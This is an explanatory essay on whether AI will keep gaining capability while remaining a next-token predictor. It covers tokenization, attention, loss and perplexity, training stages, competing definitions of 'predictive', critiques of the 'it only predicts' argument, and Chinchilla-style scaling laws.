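# Whether AI will keep gaining capability while remaining a predictive architecture

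## The forecast, and how a language model predicts

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and it writes by picking one piece, adding it to the passage and predicting again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A common forecast is that AI systems will become larger, faster, more general and better at recognising and extending patterns, while still working by predicting the next piece of data.

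The forecast joins two claims: that capability keeps growing, and that the systems remain predictive. Either could fail without the other.

### Two claims, four futures

The claim that AI will keep gaining capability can be tested against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining many test results into a single number. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer), the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year. For models without that kind of reasoning, the rise has been 6 points a year. The claim would be false if the top score stayed flat for several years while companies kept paying for new models.

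The claim about prediction would be false if the most capable systems came mainly from some other kind of training. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), they currently do not. He writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the field's many methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If both parts of the forecast hold, that description will still fit the much stronger systems of ten years from now.

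Sceptics expect AI to remain predictive but stop gaining much capability. Dean W. Ball describes and disputes this view in *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, published in The New Atlantis. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expect diminishing returns, because a system that predicts words can only give better and better approximations of what people already know. Each new model would then predict text slightly better than the last, and its users would hardly notice. Ball answers that scale has produced abilities nobody designed, and that developers since ChatGPT have used techniques that go beyond predicting internet text. His second answer supports the claim that capability will keep growing but weakens the claim that the systems will remain predictive. A rise of 14 points a year is hard to reconcile with a stall so far.

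Capability could also grow because the design changes. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li are trying to build world models, which learn how situations change and use that to predict what will happen. Oregon State University's course page *Exploration 5.3* illustrates the idea with a cat that runs from a falling rock without having studied physics. If this work succeeds, the leading systems might learn mostly from video and from acting in the world, and they might not include a text predictor at all, or only as one component. But the course page calls the method "next world prediction", so such a system could work without next-word prediction and still be predictive in a looser sense.

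The remaining combination, which gets the least discussion, is that developers exhaust the returns from predictors and switch to other designs that do no better. An agreement between companies might lead in the same direction. Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits on how well their models predict text, and pass each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's reply that this would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and time to find better ways to train. Such limits might temporarily slow capability gains while moving the field away from prediction.

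### One short sentence through a model

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Suppose a model receives the first three words.

Before a model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. That list usually has between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand entries, according to *How LLMs Actually Work* (0xkato, 2026), and a word like "tokenization" may split into "token" and "ization". Tokenizers use fragments because a list of whole words would be enormous and still have no entry for a new word, while single characters would leave the model to learn even the simplest patterns from scratch. Models famously used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry" because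 their input was numbers for chunks of the word instead of its letters. The phrase "I really like" splits simply into three tokens, one for each common word.

Each token's number picks out a row in a large table. The row is a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in later steps. In many models with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the list is 4,096 numbers long. Training sets the values in the table and tends to give related tokens similar vectors, such as "king" and "queen" or "Paris" and "France". The table gives "dog" the same vector wherever it appears, so the model also adds information about position. Without it, the later steps could not directly distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

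The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all language models today use the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017 for machine translation (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). Each transformer layer has two parts, attention and feed-forward.

Attention moves information between tokens. For every token, the layer computes three more vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update "like", it compares the query of "like" with the keys of "I", "really" and "like" itself. It converts the three resulting scores into weights that add up to one, such as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It then blends the three value vectors in those proportions and adds the blend to the vector for "like", which now carries some information about who likes something and how much. In a model that writes text, each token draws only on itself and the tokens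 before it.

The feed-forward part passes each token's vector separately through a small network that typically contains a large share of the model's parameters. The next layer then repeats both steps with its own parameters. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 61 such layers, according to Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*. Engineers have changed many details of the transformer since 2017, but the outline is the same.

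After the last layer, the model uses the final vector for "like" to compute a score for every entry in the vocabulary. It exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities. Perhaps "it" gets 0.12, "chocolate" 0.05 and "carburettor" close to 0.

The network outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a separate rule picks one. Teaching slides from Vassar College (2025) give two such rules. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities used in sampling. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If one token is ten times as likely as another at a temperature of 1,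 it is a hundred times as likely at 0.5 and only about three times as likely at 2.

Suppose the program draws "chocolate". It adds this token to the input, predicts the fifth token from the first four, and repeats the process until the text is complete. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the standard name for this loop, autoregressive modelling. The loop accounts for much of what "more general" means in the forecast. One model can translate, summarise, answer questions and write code using the same predictive machinery, according to *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and only the text before the answer differs.

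### Loss and perplexity

To find out how well a model predicts, developers run it on text that already exists and check how much probability it gave to each token that really came next. If that probability is p, the model's surprise at the token is −ln p. The surprise is zero when the model was certain and right, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. The loss is the average surprise over all T tokens of the text:

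loss = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

Suppose the model gave "like" a probability of 0.5 after "I really", and "chocolate" a probability of 0.05 after "I really like". The first surprise is 0.69 and the second is 3.00, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.84. Doubling the probability of "chocolate" to 0.1 would cut the loss by 0.35. Raising the probability of "like" from 0.5 to 1 would cut it by the same amount, because the reduction depends only on the ratio by which a probability improves. A model can therefore gain as much from slightly better predictions of unusual words as from perfect predictions of common ones.

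Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Here it is about 6.3, so the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among about six equally likely tokens. For "like" alone the perplexity is 2, and for "chocolate" alone it is 20.

The same quantity measures compression. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, takes the logarithm to base 2, which gives the surprise in bits. The surprise is 1 bit for "like" and about 4.3 bits for "chocolate". Storing each token takes at least that many bits when the reader has the same model, and practical coding methods come very close to this minimum on long texts. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor, and Pachocki uses the two words interchangeably.

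Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Loss is averaged per token, so a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model more to guess per token and raises the loss of an equally good model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also lists differences in data and training methods, and concludes that for now a company's figures are most useful for tracking its own models over time.

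### Parameters, compute and the stages of training

Everything the model computes depends on its parameters, the numbers in its table of vectors and its layers. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, the table alone has about 205 million parameters. GPT-3, a forerunner of the models in ChatGPT, had 175 billion (*Words as Difference Makers*, 2026). DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion but uses only 37 billion to process a token, because it sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks.

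Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, starts with random parameters, so the model's predictions are useless at first. The training program takes a stretch of text, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and computes the loss. It then calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next stretch. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at each position is the token that comes next. Repeating these small corrections over an enormous amount of text produces a model that predicts well.

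Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. It grows roughly with the number of parameters in use per token multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. Loss falls in a regular way as parameters, data and compute increase, and researchers describe this relation with formulas called scaling laws. Training takes a huge amount of compute, but often less than outsiders assume. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many of them far less, according to 机器之心's Chinese-language report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of those models set new highs in capability. Capability can therefore advance without record-breaking training runs, which makes "larger" a weaker part of the forecast than it sounds.

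A pretrained model continues text, so it may continue a question with more questions. Later training turns it into an assistant. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, which the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* describes as structurally similar to pretraining because the model still learns to predict text, but now from carefully selected good answers that people wrote as demonstrations. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Reinforcement learning that uses automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

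According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness, the software around the model, lets it apply what it knows. Pretraining loss measures only the first of these. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve science problems or write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and Lorica credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's published curve as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 on. The curve is based on a small sample of text, and a change of tokenizer may distort its early part. Even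 so, anyone who judged capability by loss alone would have seen little progress in years when the models were getting much better.

### What the loss rewards

Pretraining directly rewards pattern recognition. A pattern here is any regularity that makes the next token less surprising, such as "like" often following "I really", a plural subject taking a plural verb, or an open bracket being closed later. The loss measures average surprise, so pretraining rewards learning any regularity that lowers it, whether shallow or deep.

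Experiments show that language models predict partly from shallow statistical patterns. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares models' predictions during training with the statistics of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For runs of one to five words, the predictions came to follow those statistics in transformers from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and also in RWKV and Mamba, which are not transformers. Larger models ended up relying less on the shortest runs. The match across designs suggests that this behaviour comes more from the training objective and the data than from the transformer architecture.

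Predicting one token at a time can also capture patterns that stretch over long passages. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so a model that got every token's probability right would get the passage's probability right too. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, proved a version of this for recurrent networks, an older design that processes text in order and carries a running summary forward. They showed that optimising next-token prediction yields a model whose output closely resembles its training documents. When the model is given the opening of a new document from the same source, no test of limited complexity can tell its next k tokens from the real ones. The required network size grows only moderately with k (as a polynomial) and does not depend on the length of the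 document.

However, both the proof and the measured gains from scale concern new text of the same kind as the training text. We can't tell from a low loss how well a model will do on a kind of problem that its training data did not contain.

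## What "purely predictive architecture" can mean

Engineers use "architecture" for the arrangement of computations inside a model, such as the transformer. Writers on the future of AI often use it more broadly. You On AI's *Text Prediction as Architecture*, an entry in an online guide, uses the word for the training goal of predicting the next token. It could equally refer to the way a finished model produces text. AI might stay predictive in one sense but not another, so each needs its own definition and test.

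### Design, objective and use

A network has a predictive architecture if it takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token, p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁), where xₖ is the token at position k. This definition covers only the network's input and output. Mamba replaces attention with a different kind of layer, but it is still predictive because it outputs next-token probabilities. A transformer whose last layer outputs only a single score for the quality of an essay is not predictive. Whether leading systems keep using transformers is therefore a separate question from whether they remain predictive. They would have abandoned predictive architecture if a pass through the network no longer gave probabilities for the next token.

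A training objective is predictive if it rewards a model for giving high probability to data that already exists. In pretraining, the model cannot influence the right answer. If a text continues "I really like" with "chocolate", then "chocolate" is the right answer whatever the model predicts. Reinforcement learning has no right answer of this kind. It maximises the average reward over texts that the model writes, while pretraining minimises the loss on existing texts. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, points out that both procedures make certain tokens more likely, pretraining because they came next in the data and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because they belonged to an answer that earned a high reward.

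Extensive reinforcement learning changes what a model's probabilities mean. In a pretrained model, 0.05 for "chocolate" is a forecast, and anyone can check it by counting how often the word follows in similar text. After reinforcement learning, 0.05 is how often the model will choose the word, and there is no outside frequency for it to match. McGoldrick compares two chess programs that both output a next move. One predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play, while the other chooses the move most likely to win, which it has learned partly from its own games.

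On the strictest reading, developers abandon the predictive objective as soon as they use any reward-based training. A more informative sign of a move away from prediction would be if the developers of a leading general system skipped pretraining or found that it contributed little.

A model is used predictively if its parameters are fixed and it writes by drawing one token after another from its own probabilities, with nothing else affecting the result. This is no longer true when other software runs the model's commands or chooses among its answers, or when the parameters keep changing during use. Writing one token at a time is weak evidence about how far ahead a system plans. As *next token prediction is a misleading term* points out, a driver heading to a distant city also takes one turn at a time.

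How a language model is used can greatly affect its capability. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) gives the example of GeneGPT, which lets the language model Codex query genetics databases without changing the model itself. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

### Seven hard cases

The table applies the definitions strictly. "Loosely" marks a system that predicts something other than the next piece of data.

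| System | Design | Objective | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | OpenAI trained it only to predict text, and it writes by continuing a passage. |
| Mixture-of-experts transformer, after pretraining only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Each token goes through only a few of the feed-forward blocks, but the output is still next-token probabilities. |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning that still emits token probabilities | Yes | Partly | Yes | Training started with prediction and ended with reward. |
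| Agent with tools and stored notes | Yes | Partly | No | The model inside emits token probabilities, but other software carries out its commands and feeds back results and notes. |
| Text diffusion model | No | Loosely | No | It learns to restore damaged text and works on many positions at once. |
| JEPA | No | Loosely | No | It predicts an abstract summary of the data, and its designers want it to guide actions. |
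| AlphaZero | Partly | No | No | It gives each move a probability, but it learned from its own games and picks moves by search. |

GPT-3 is the clearest case of a pure predictor. Ball writes in The New Atlantis that most language models before ChatGPT truly were next-word predictors. Kelsey Piper gives an example from GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. Asked who was president in 1880, GPT-2 treated the question as the start of a sentence and continued it with invented political history. A mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek V3, differs from GPT-3 in how much of the network each token uses. This is a large engineering change, but it doesn't affect whether the network is a predictor.

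Whether an agent counts as purely predictive depends on what is included in the system. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) distinguishes the language model from the harness that runs it, while Gary Marcus considers the whole product. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he describes leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. One file of 3,167 lines contains 486 branch points of ordinary if-then logic, and Marcus concludes that Claude Code is not a pure language model. Lin's account is compatible with that conclusion, since the loop of model and tools can act as a decision-maker even though each call to the model is still next-token prediction. Marcus also credits the if-then logic, rather than scale, for Claude Code's quality, but the leaked file cannot establish that. A better test would be to put a much weaker model into the same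 software and see how much of the ability remains.

JEPA is an awkward case because its full name is Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, JEPA compresses what it sees into an abstract state and leaves out unnecessary detail, whereas a language model predicts the actual words. JEPA's prediction target is therefore a network's output, not something found in text or video. LeCun offers JEPA as an alternative to language models, so it would be strange to count its success in favour of a forecast that language models' way of working will last, even though its name includes "predictive".

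AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, shows why design alone is a weak test of whether a system is purely predictive. Its network gives every legal move a probability, much as a language model does for every token, and DeepMind trained those probabilities with a loss of the same form as a language model's. But the moves the network learned to match came from AlphaZero's own search during its own games, so they did not exist before training began. The training objective distinguishes AlphaZero from GPT-3 much more clearly than the shape of the output does.

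### Too loose and too strict

If "predictive" covered any system whose output can be described as a series of predictions, it would cover even a program that writes whole sentences at once. Next-token probabilities determine the probability of any passage, and the probabilities of passages also determine next-token probabilities. Suppose the program produces "I like tea" 30% of the time, "I like coffee" 20% of the time, and sentences with other openings the rest of the time. After "I like", its next word is "tea" with a probability of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, even though the program never computes this probability. Cao and Vempala state the general fact that writing a document token by token is statistically equivalent to generating it whole.

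On this definition, text diffusion models and novelists are both next-token predictors. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* extends the point from text to the senses, drawing on predictive coding, the neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting what its senses will register next. If the theory is right, even an exact electronic copy of a human brain would confirm the forecast, and it is hard to think of any capable system that would refute it.

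The strictest definition of "purely predictive" requires every stage of training to use next-token prediction. By that definition, the forecast has been false since 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained partly on people's ratings of its answers. The companies behind today's leading models all use reinforcement learning.

Much of the public quarrel comes from switching between definitions. Piper writes that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are not simply next-token predictors. A reader objected in the comments that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage, because later training only shifts the probabilities. Both are right, because Piper is talking about the training objective and the reader is talking about the design. They also disagree about what pretraining contributes. Piper attributes almost all of the intelligent behaviour we see in AI to training after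 pretraining, while the reader holds that almost all of the information in a model is there by the end of pretraining. Both could be partly true, since a model may contain information it cannot yet use.

Given that disagreement, the version of the claim most worth arguing about is that predicting existing data will remain the main source of the leading systems' capability. Pachocki's description of the field implies that it is the main source now. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, has raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build AI without any human data, Transformer reports. If its systems overtook the language models, the forecast would fail on every definition except the loosest. A training stage's share of compute is easier to measure than its contribution to capability, but it can mislead because a short stage may add a lot of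 capability.

Whether the best systems will still output next-token probabilities is also an open question, but a less important one. A text diffusion model could take the lead, but it would still have learned most of what it knew by reconstructing human writing. The mode of use is largely settled, because developers have already given their models tools and stored notes and have no obvious reason to remove them.

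### The "it only predicts" argument

Some critics draw a much stronger conclusion from the word "predictive". If they are right, the two halves of the forecast conflict, because a system that stays predictive can never gain the abilities that matter most. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A language model's training objective is to predict the next token.
2. A system can do only what its training objective names.
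3. Predicting the next token is neither reasoning nor understanding.
4. So a language model cannot reason or understand.

Critics usually state the first and third steps but not the second, although the conclusion does not follow without it. For example, Tyler Austin Harper wrote in an Atlantic article, which The Argument disputes, that language models produce writing "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses".

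The first premise is true of pretraining but incomplete for the models people use. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) compares language models with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy because children played with it and the manufacturer then improved it for that use, adding colours and moulds. By contrast, people use the spray WD-40 as a lubricant, but its maker designed it to displace water and seems never to have changed the formula for the new use. Language models resemble Play-Doh because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

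The argument depends mostly on its second premise. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) makes the same inference in technical terms. It says that successful pretraining gives a model a representation of the text that is as informative as possible about the next token and as uninformative as possible about every other task, including giving sentences a meaning. It concludes that a pretrained model contains no meaning. But other tasks overlap with predicting the next token. To predict the word after "Nine plus nine makes", a model needs the sum, and a representation without it would predict worse. Training pushes a model to discard only information that doesn't help prediction, and the meaning of a sentence often helps predict the next sentence.

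There are also plain counterexamples. Ball recounts that in 2017 Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, trained a model to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. It turned out to be one of the best systems of its day at telling whether a review was positive or negative. Nobody had set that as a goal, but angry and happy reviews continue differently, so detecting the mood improved the model's predictions. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* uses humans as its example. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, but the brains it produced can do algebra or choose celibacy.

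Grzankowski and colleagues give a simpler example of two models trained to predict the next token, one that can answer questions about baseball and one that can give baking advice. The shared objective cannot explain why the first is bad at baking, so one has to look at what each model learned. They also ask why anyone describing what a model "really" does should stop at prediction. At a lower level the model only multiplies numbers, and nobody takes that to mean it cannot handle words.

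An objective therefore does not determine how a model meets it. A model might predict the next token by reasoning or by shallow tricks, and we can't tell which from the reply. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* imagines an interview in which a physics student questions a professor. To predict the professor's answer well, a model would have to work out some physics. This argument is persuasive for perfect prediction, but an actual model predicts imperfectly and may have learned the professor's phrasing and little of the physics.

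The better deflationary arguments start from this gap and do not need the second premise. Marcus wrote in 2023, in a passage that Ball quotes, that language models compute some statistics of word use but cannot understand because they lack "generative world models". Researchers can test that claim by examining the models' internals. *Epicycles All The Way Down* offers a reason to expect shallow learning. Many different programs can produce the same data, so a model that fits its training text has probably found a workable approximation and missed the rule that generated the text. The essay cites models that learned to predict the orbits of planets without learning the law of gravity. It also accepts that models sometimes find the underlying rule when the data are varied enough. In this form the argument is a prediction that training usually produces shallow learning, and how often it does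 may vary by subject. People who learn from examples also face many rules that fit, and scientists have often found the underlying one.

Mathematics is a good test of the conclusion because a correct proof is hard to fake. A mathematician writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* vowed never to trust a proof from a language model without being able to verify it, since such a model "is just predicting what text will come next". In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced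 that several checkers had accepted all of it. The demand for verification was sensible and the proof met it, but it is hard to say what Claude contributed if it cannot reason.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight, which AI proofs have not done. Their objection is about what mathematics is for, so it could be right without showing any limit on what AI can do. It also fits some results better than others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have explained an AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

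Claude is not a pure predictor, since Anthropic trains it partly by reward and it works with tools in products such as Claude Code. A defender of the "it only predicts" argument could point this out, but that would limit the argument to models like GPT-3 and give no reason to expect today's systems to stop improving. The proof does not settle whether next-token prediction alone could have produced systems as capable as today's.

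## What more size, data and computing power buy

The effect of scale is the easiest part of the forecast to quantify. Before a pretraining run starts, developers can estimate how far a bigger model, more text or more compute will lower the loss, and their estimates are usually within a few percent of the actual result. The estimates rest on a simple formula, which also implies that each further improvement requires a much larger increase in model size, text or compute than the last.

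### The scaling formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They then looked for a formula that would reproduce all the final losses, and settled on this one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It is above zero because nobody can fully predict text, however well they know the language. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training text. A and B set how big these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Both terms are power laws, so a tenfold increase in N always divides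 the size term by 10^a, whatever the model's starting size.

The constants that Hoffmann's team published turned out to be off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the losses from the colours of dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, because the team averaged errors where it should have summed them, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse still. The new version is:

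L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The first row of the table below applies it to Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann's team built to test their ideas. Each later row multiplies both parameters and tokens by ten. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so each row needs a hundred times as much compute as the one above it.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Size term | Data term | Loss |
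|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.088 and the second by only 0.039. Perplexity falls from 7.2 to 6.6 and then to 6.3. Each halving of the part of the loss above E takes about 49 times as much compute.

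Size and data also have to grow together. An infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of 1.892, slightly worse than the loss of the 700-billion-parameter model in the second row.

A fall of 0.088 in the average loss can reflect a large improvement on hard tokens, because the average covers all tokens and most are easy. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured the loss on each of about ten million tokens. Values near zero were by far the most common, and a minority of hard tokens made up most of the average. If the whole gain fell evenly on one token in twenty, the model would give each of those tokens nearly six times the probability it gave before. Those tokens could include the answer to a sum or the name of a drug.

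For long-run forecasts, the least certain constant is E. Besiroglu and colleagues put its standard error at 0.03, and the loss of the model in the second row is only 0.069 above E. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how much further loss can fall in total, although it is a good guide to the effect of the next tenfold increase.

### Kaplan's rule, Hoffmann's rule and later repairs

Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by 5%. Their formula had no term like Chinchilla's E, although they noted that the curve must flatten eventually. They also found that a transformer's shape hardly affects its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers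 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams disagreed about how to use more compute. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann's rule multiplies each by about 3.2. To test its rule, Hoffmann's team compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model trained with the same amount of compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. The refitted formula shows that Gopher had too little training text for its size, since its data term is 0.132 and its size term only 0.050.

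*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) traces the disagreement between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's rules to three features of Kaplan's procedure. The exponent that links the best model size to the compute budget was 0.88 for Kaplan and 0.5 for Hoffmann. Porian's team repeated Kaplan's procedure, got about 0.85, and then corrected the procedure one step at a time. Counting the compute used by the model's last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.70. Kaplan's team had also used a long warm-up, the early period in which training takes deliberately small steps, and small models spent most of their short runs in it. A shorter warm-up lowered the exponent to 0.60, and tuning the training settings separately for each model size brought it to about 0.5. Hoffmann's team had blamed the schedule by which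 the steps shrink towards the end of training, but changing that schedule had little effect.

Forecasts based on smooth scaling curves can still be wrong. Kaplan's curves were smooth across many orders of magnitude, but the advice drawn from them was wrong because small models had been trained in a way that handicapped them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares the two teams' fits of loss against compute and finds that the results also depend on how compute is counted. Kaplan's form fits better when compute excludes the table of token vectors, and Hoffmann's fits better when compute includes it.

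Hoffmann's rule is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original paper differ by up to 15.2% from what a standard calculation gives, but that the ratio stays near 20 whichever counts are used. Developers deliberately ignore the rule because it minimises only the computing power used in training, and a company that will run a model billions of times would rather have a smaller one trained for longer. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), which is over ten times the recommended amount.

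The formula is least accurate for such lopsided models. It adds the size term to the data term, so more data helps a small model as much as a large one. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) checked this on two large grids of training runs and found that size and data reinforce each other. Their version raises the sum of the two terms to a further power k before adding E, and is the same as Hoffmann's formula when k = 1. It reduced the average error for runs well beyond the fitted range from 5.2% to 0.7% on Meta's own grid, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other. An error of 5% on a loss of 2 is 0.1, which is more than the total reduction in loss from the hundredfold increase in compute in the table above.

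The two formulas also differ on the best ratio of tokens to parameters, by a factor of 100 at the scale of today's largest runs. Videau and colleagues' ratio fits their measurements better, but those measurements come from runs thousands of times smaller, so both ratios are extrapolations at the largest scale.

Other repairs matter less. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a popular shortcut for fitting the curves is biased even on perfect artificial data, and estimated that the bias would waste about $1.4 million of compute on a training run the size of Llama 3's. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that general-purpose curve-fitting methods describe Chinchilla's own data better than Hoffmann's formula does, though both lead to similar compute allocations. The formula is best treated as a convenient summary of a curve that nobody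 has derived from first principles for a full-size model.

### Why the loss follows a power law

If theorists knew why the loss follows a power law, they could say whether the pattern will continue and whether anyone can make the curve steeper. They have several explanations, and most trace the pattern to the data.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) treats learning as approximating a smooth surface with d dimensions, where d is the number of independent ways the data can vary. A larger network can divide the surface into smaller patches and fit each one more closely. Halving the width of the patches divides the loss by 2⁴ but requires 2^d times as many patches, so the loss falls roughly in proportion to network size raised to the power −4/d. The larger d is, the more slowly the loss falls as the network grows.

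Michaud and colleagues assume that predicting text takes a huge number of separate pieces of knowledge, or skills, which a model either has or lacks, and that it learns the most useful ones first. Suppose the k-th most common skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1). A model that has learned the first n skills still lacks the rarer ones, and adding up their shares gives a remaining loss proportional to 1/n^α. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, so the remaining loss is a power law in model size.

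"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" used an artificial task with 500 subtasks to show that average loss can fall smoothly even when networks learn each subtask suddenly. The networks learned the more common subtasks first. The paper's account fits real text less well. It implies that the data exponent equals the size exponent divided by one plus the size exponent. Besiroglu's size exponent of 0.3478 would give a data exponent of 0.26, but the measured value is 0.37.

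A more recent theory uses only two measurable properties of a text collection to predict how fast loss falls as the amount of training text grows. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that a model can use a distant token only if it has seen enough text to tell a real connection from chance. The connection between two tokens n places apart weakens roughly as 1/n^β, and the noise in an estimate from P tokens of text falls as 1/√P, so the model's useful range grows as P^(1/(2β)). As the range n grows, uncertainty about the next token falls as 1/n^γ, so the loss falls as 1/P^(γ/(2β)). This formula requires no fitting to the loss curves. It matched the measured curves of small transformers trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles, which is impressive, though both collections are tiny by current standards.

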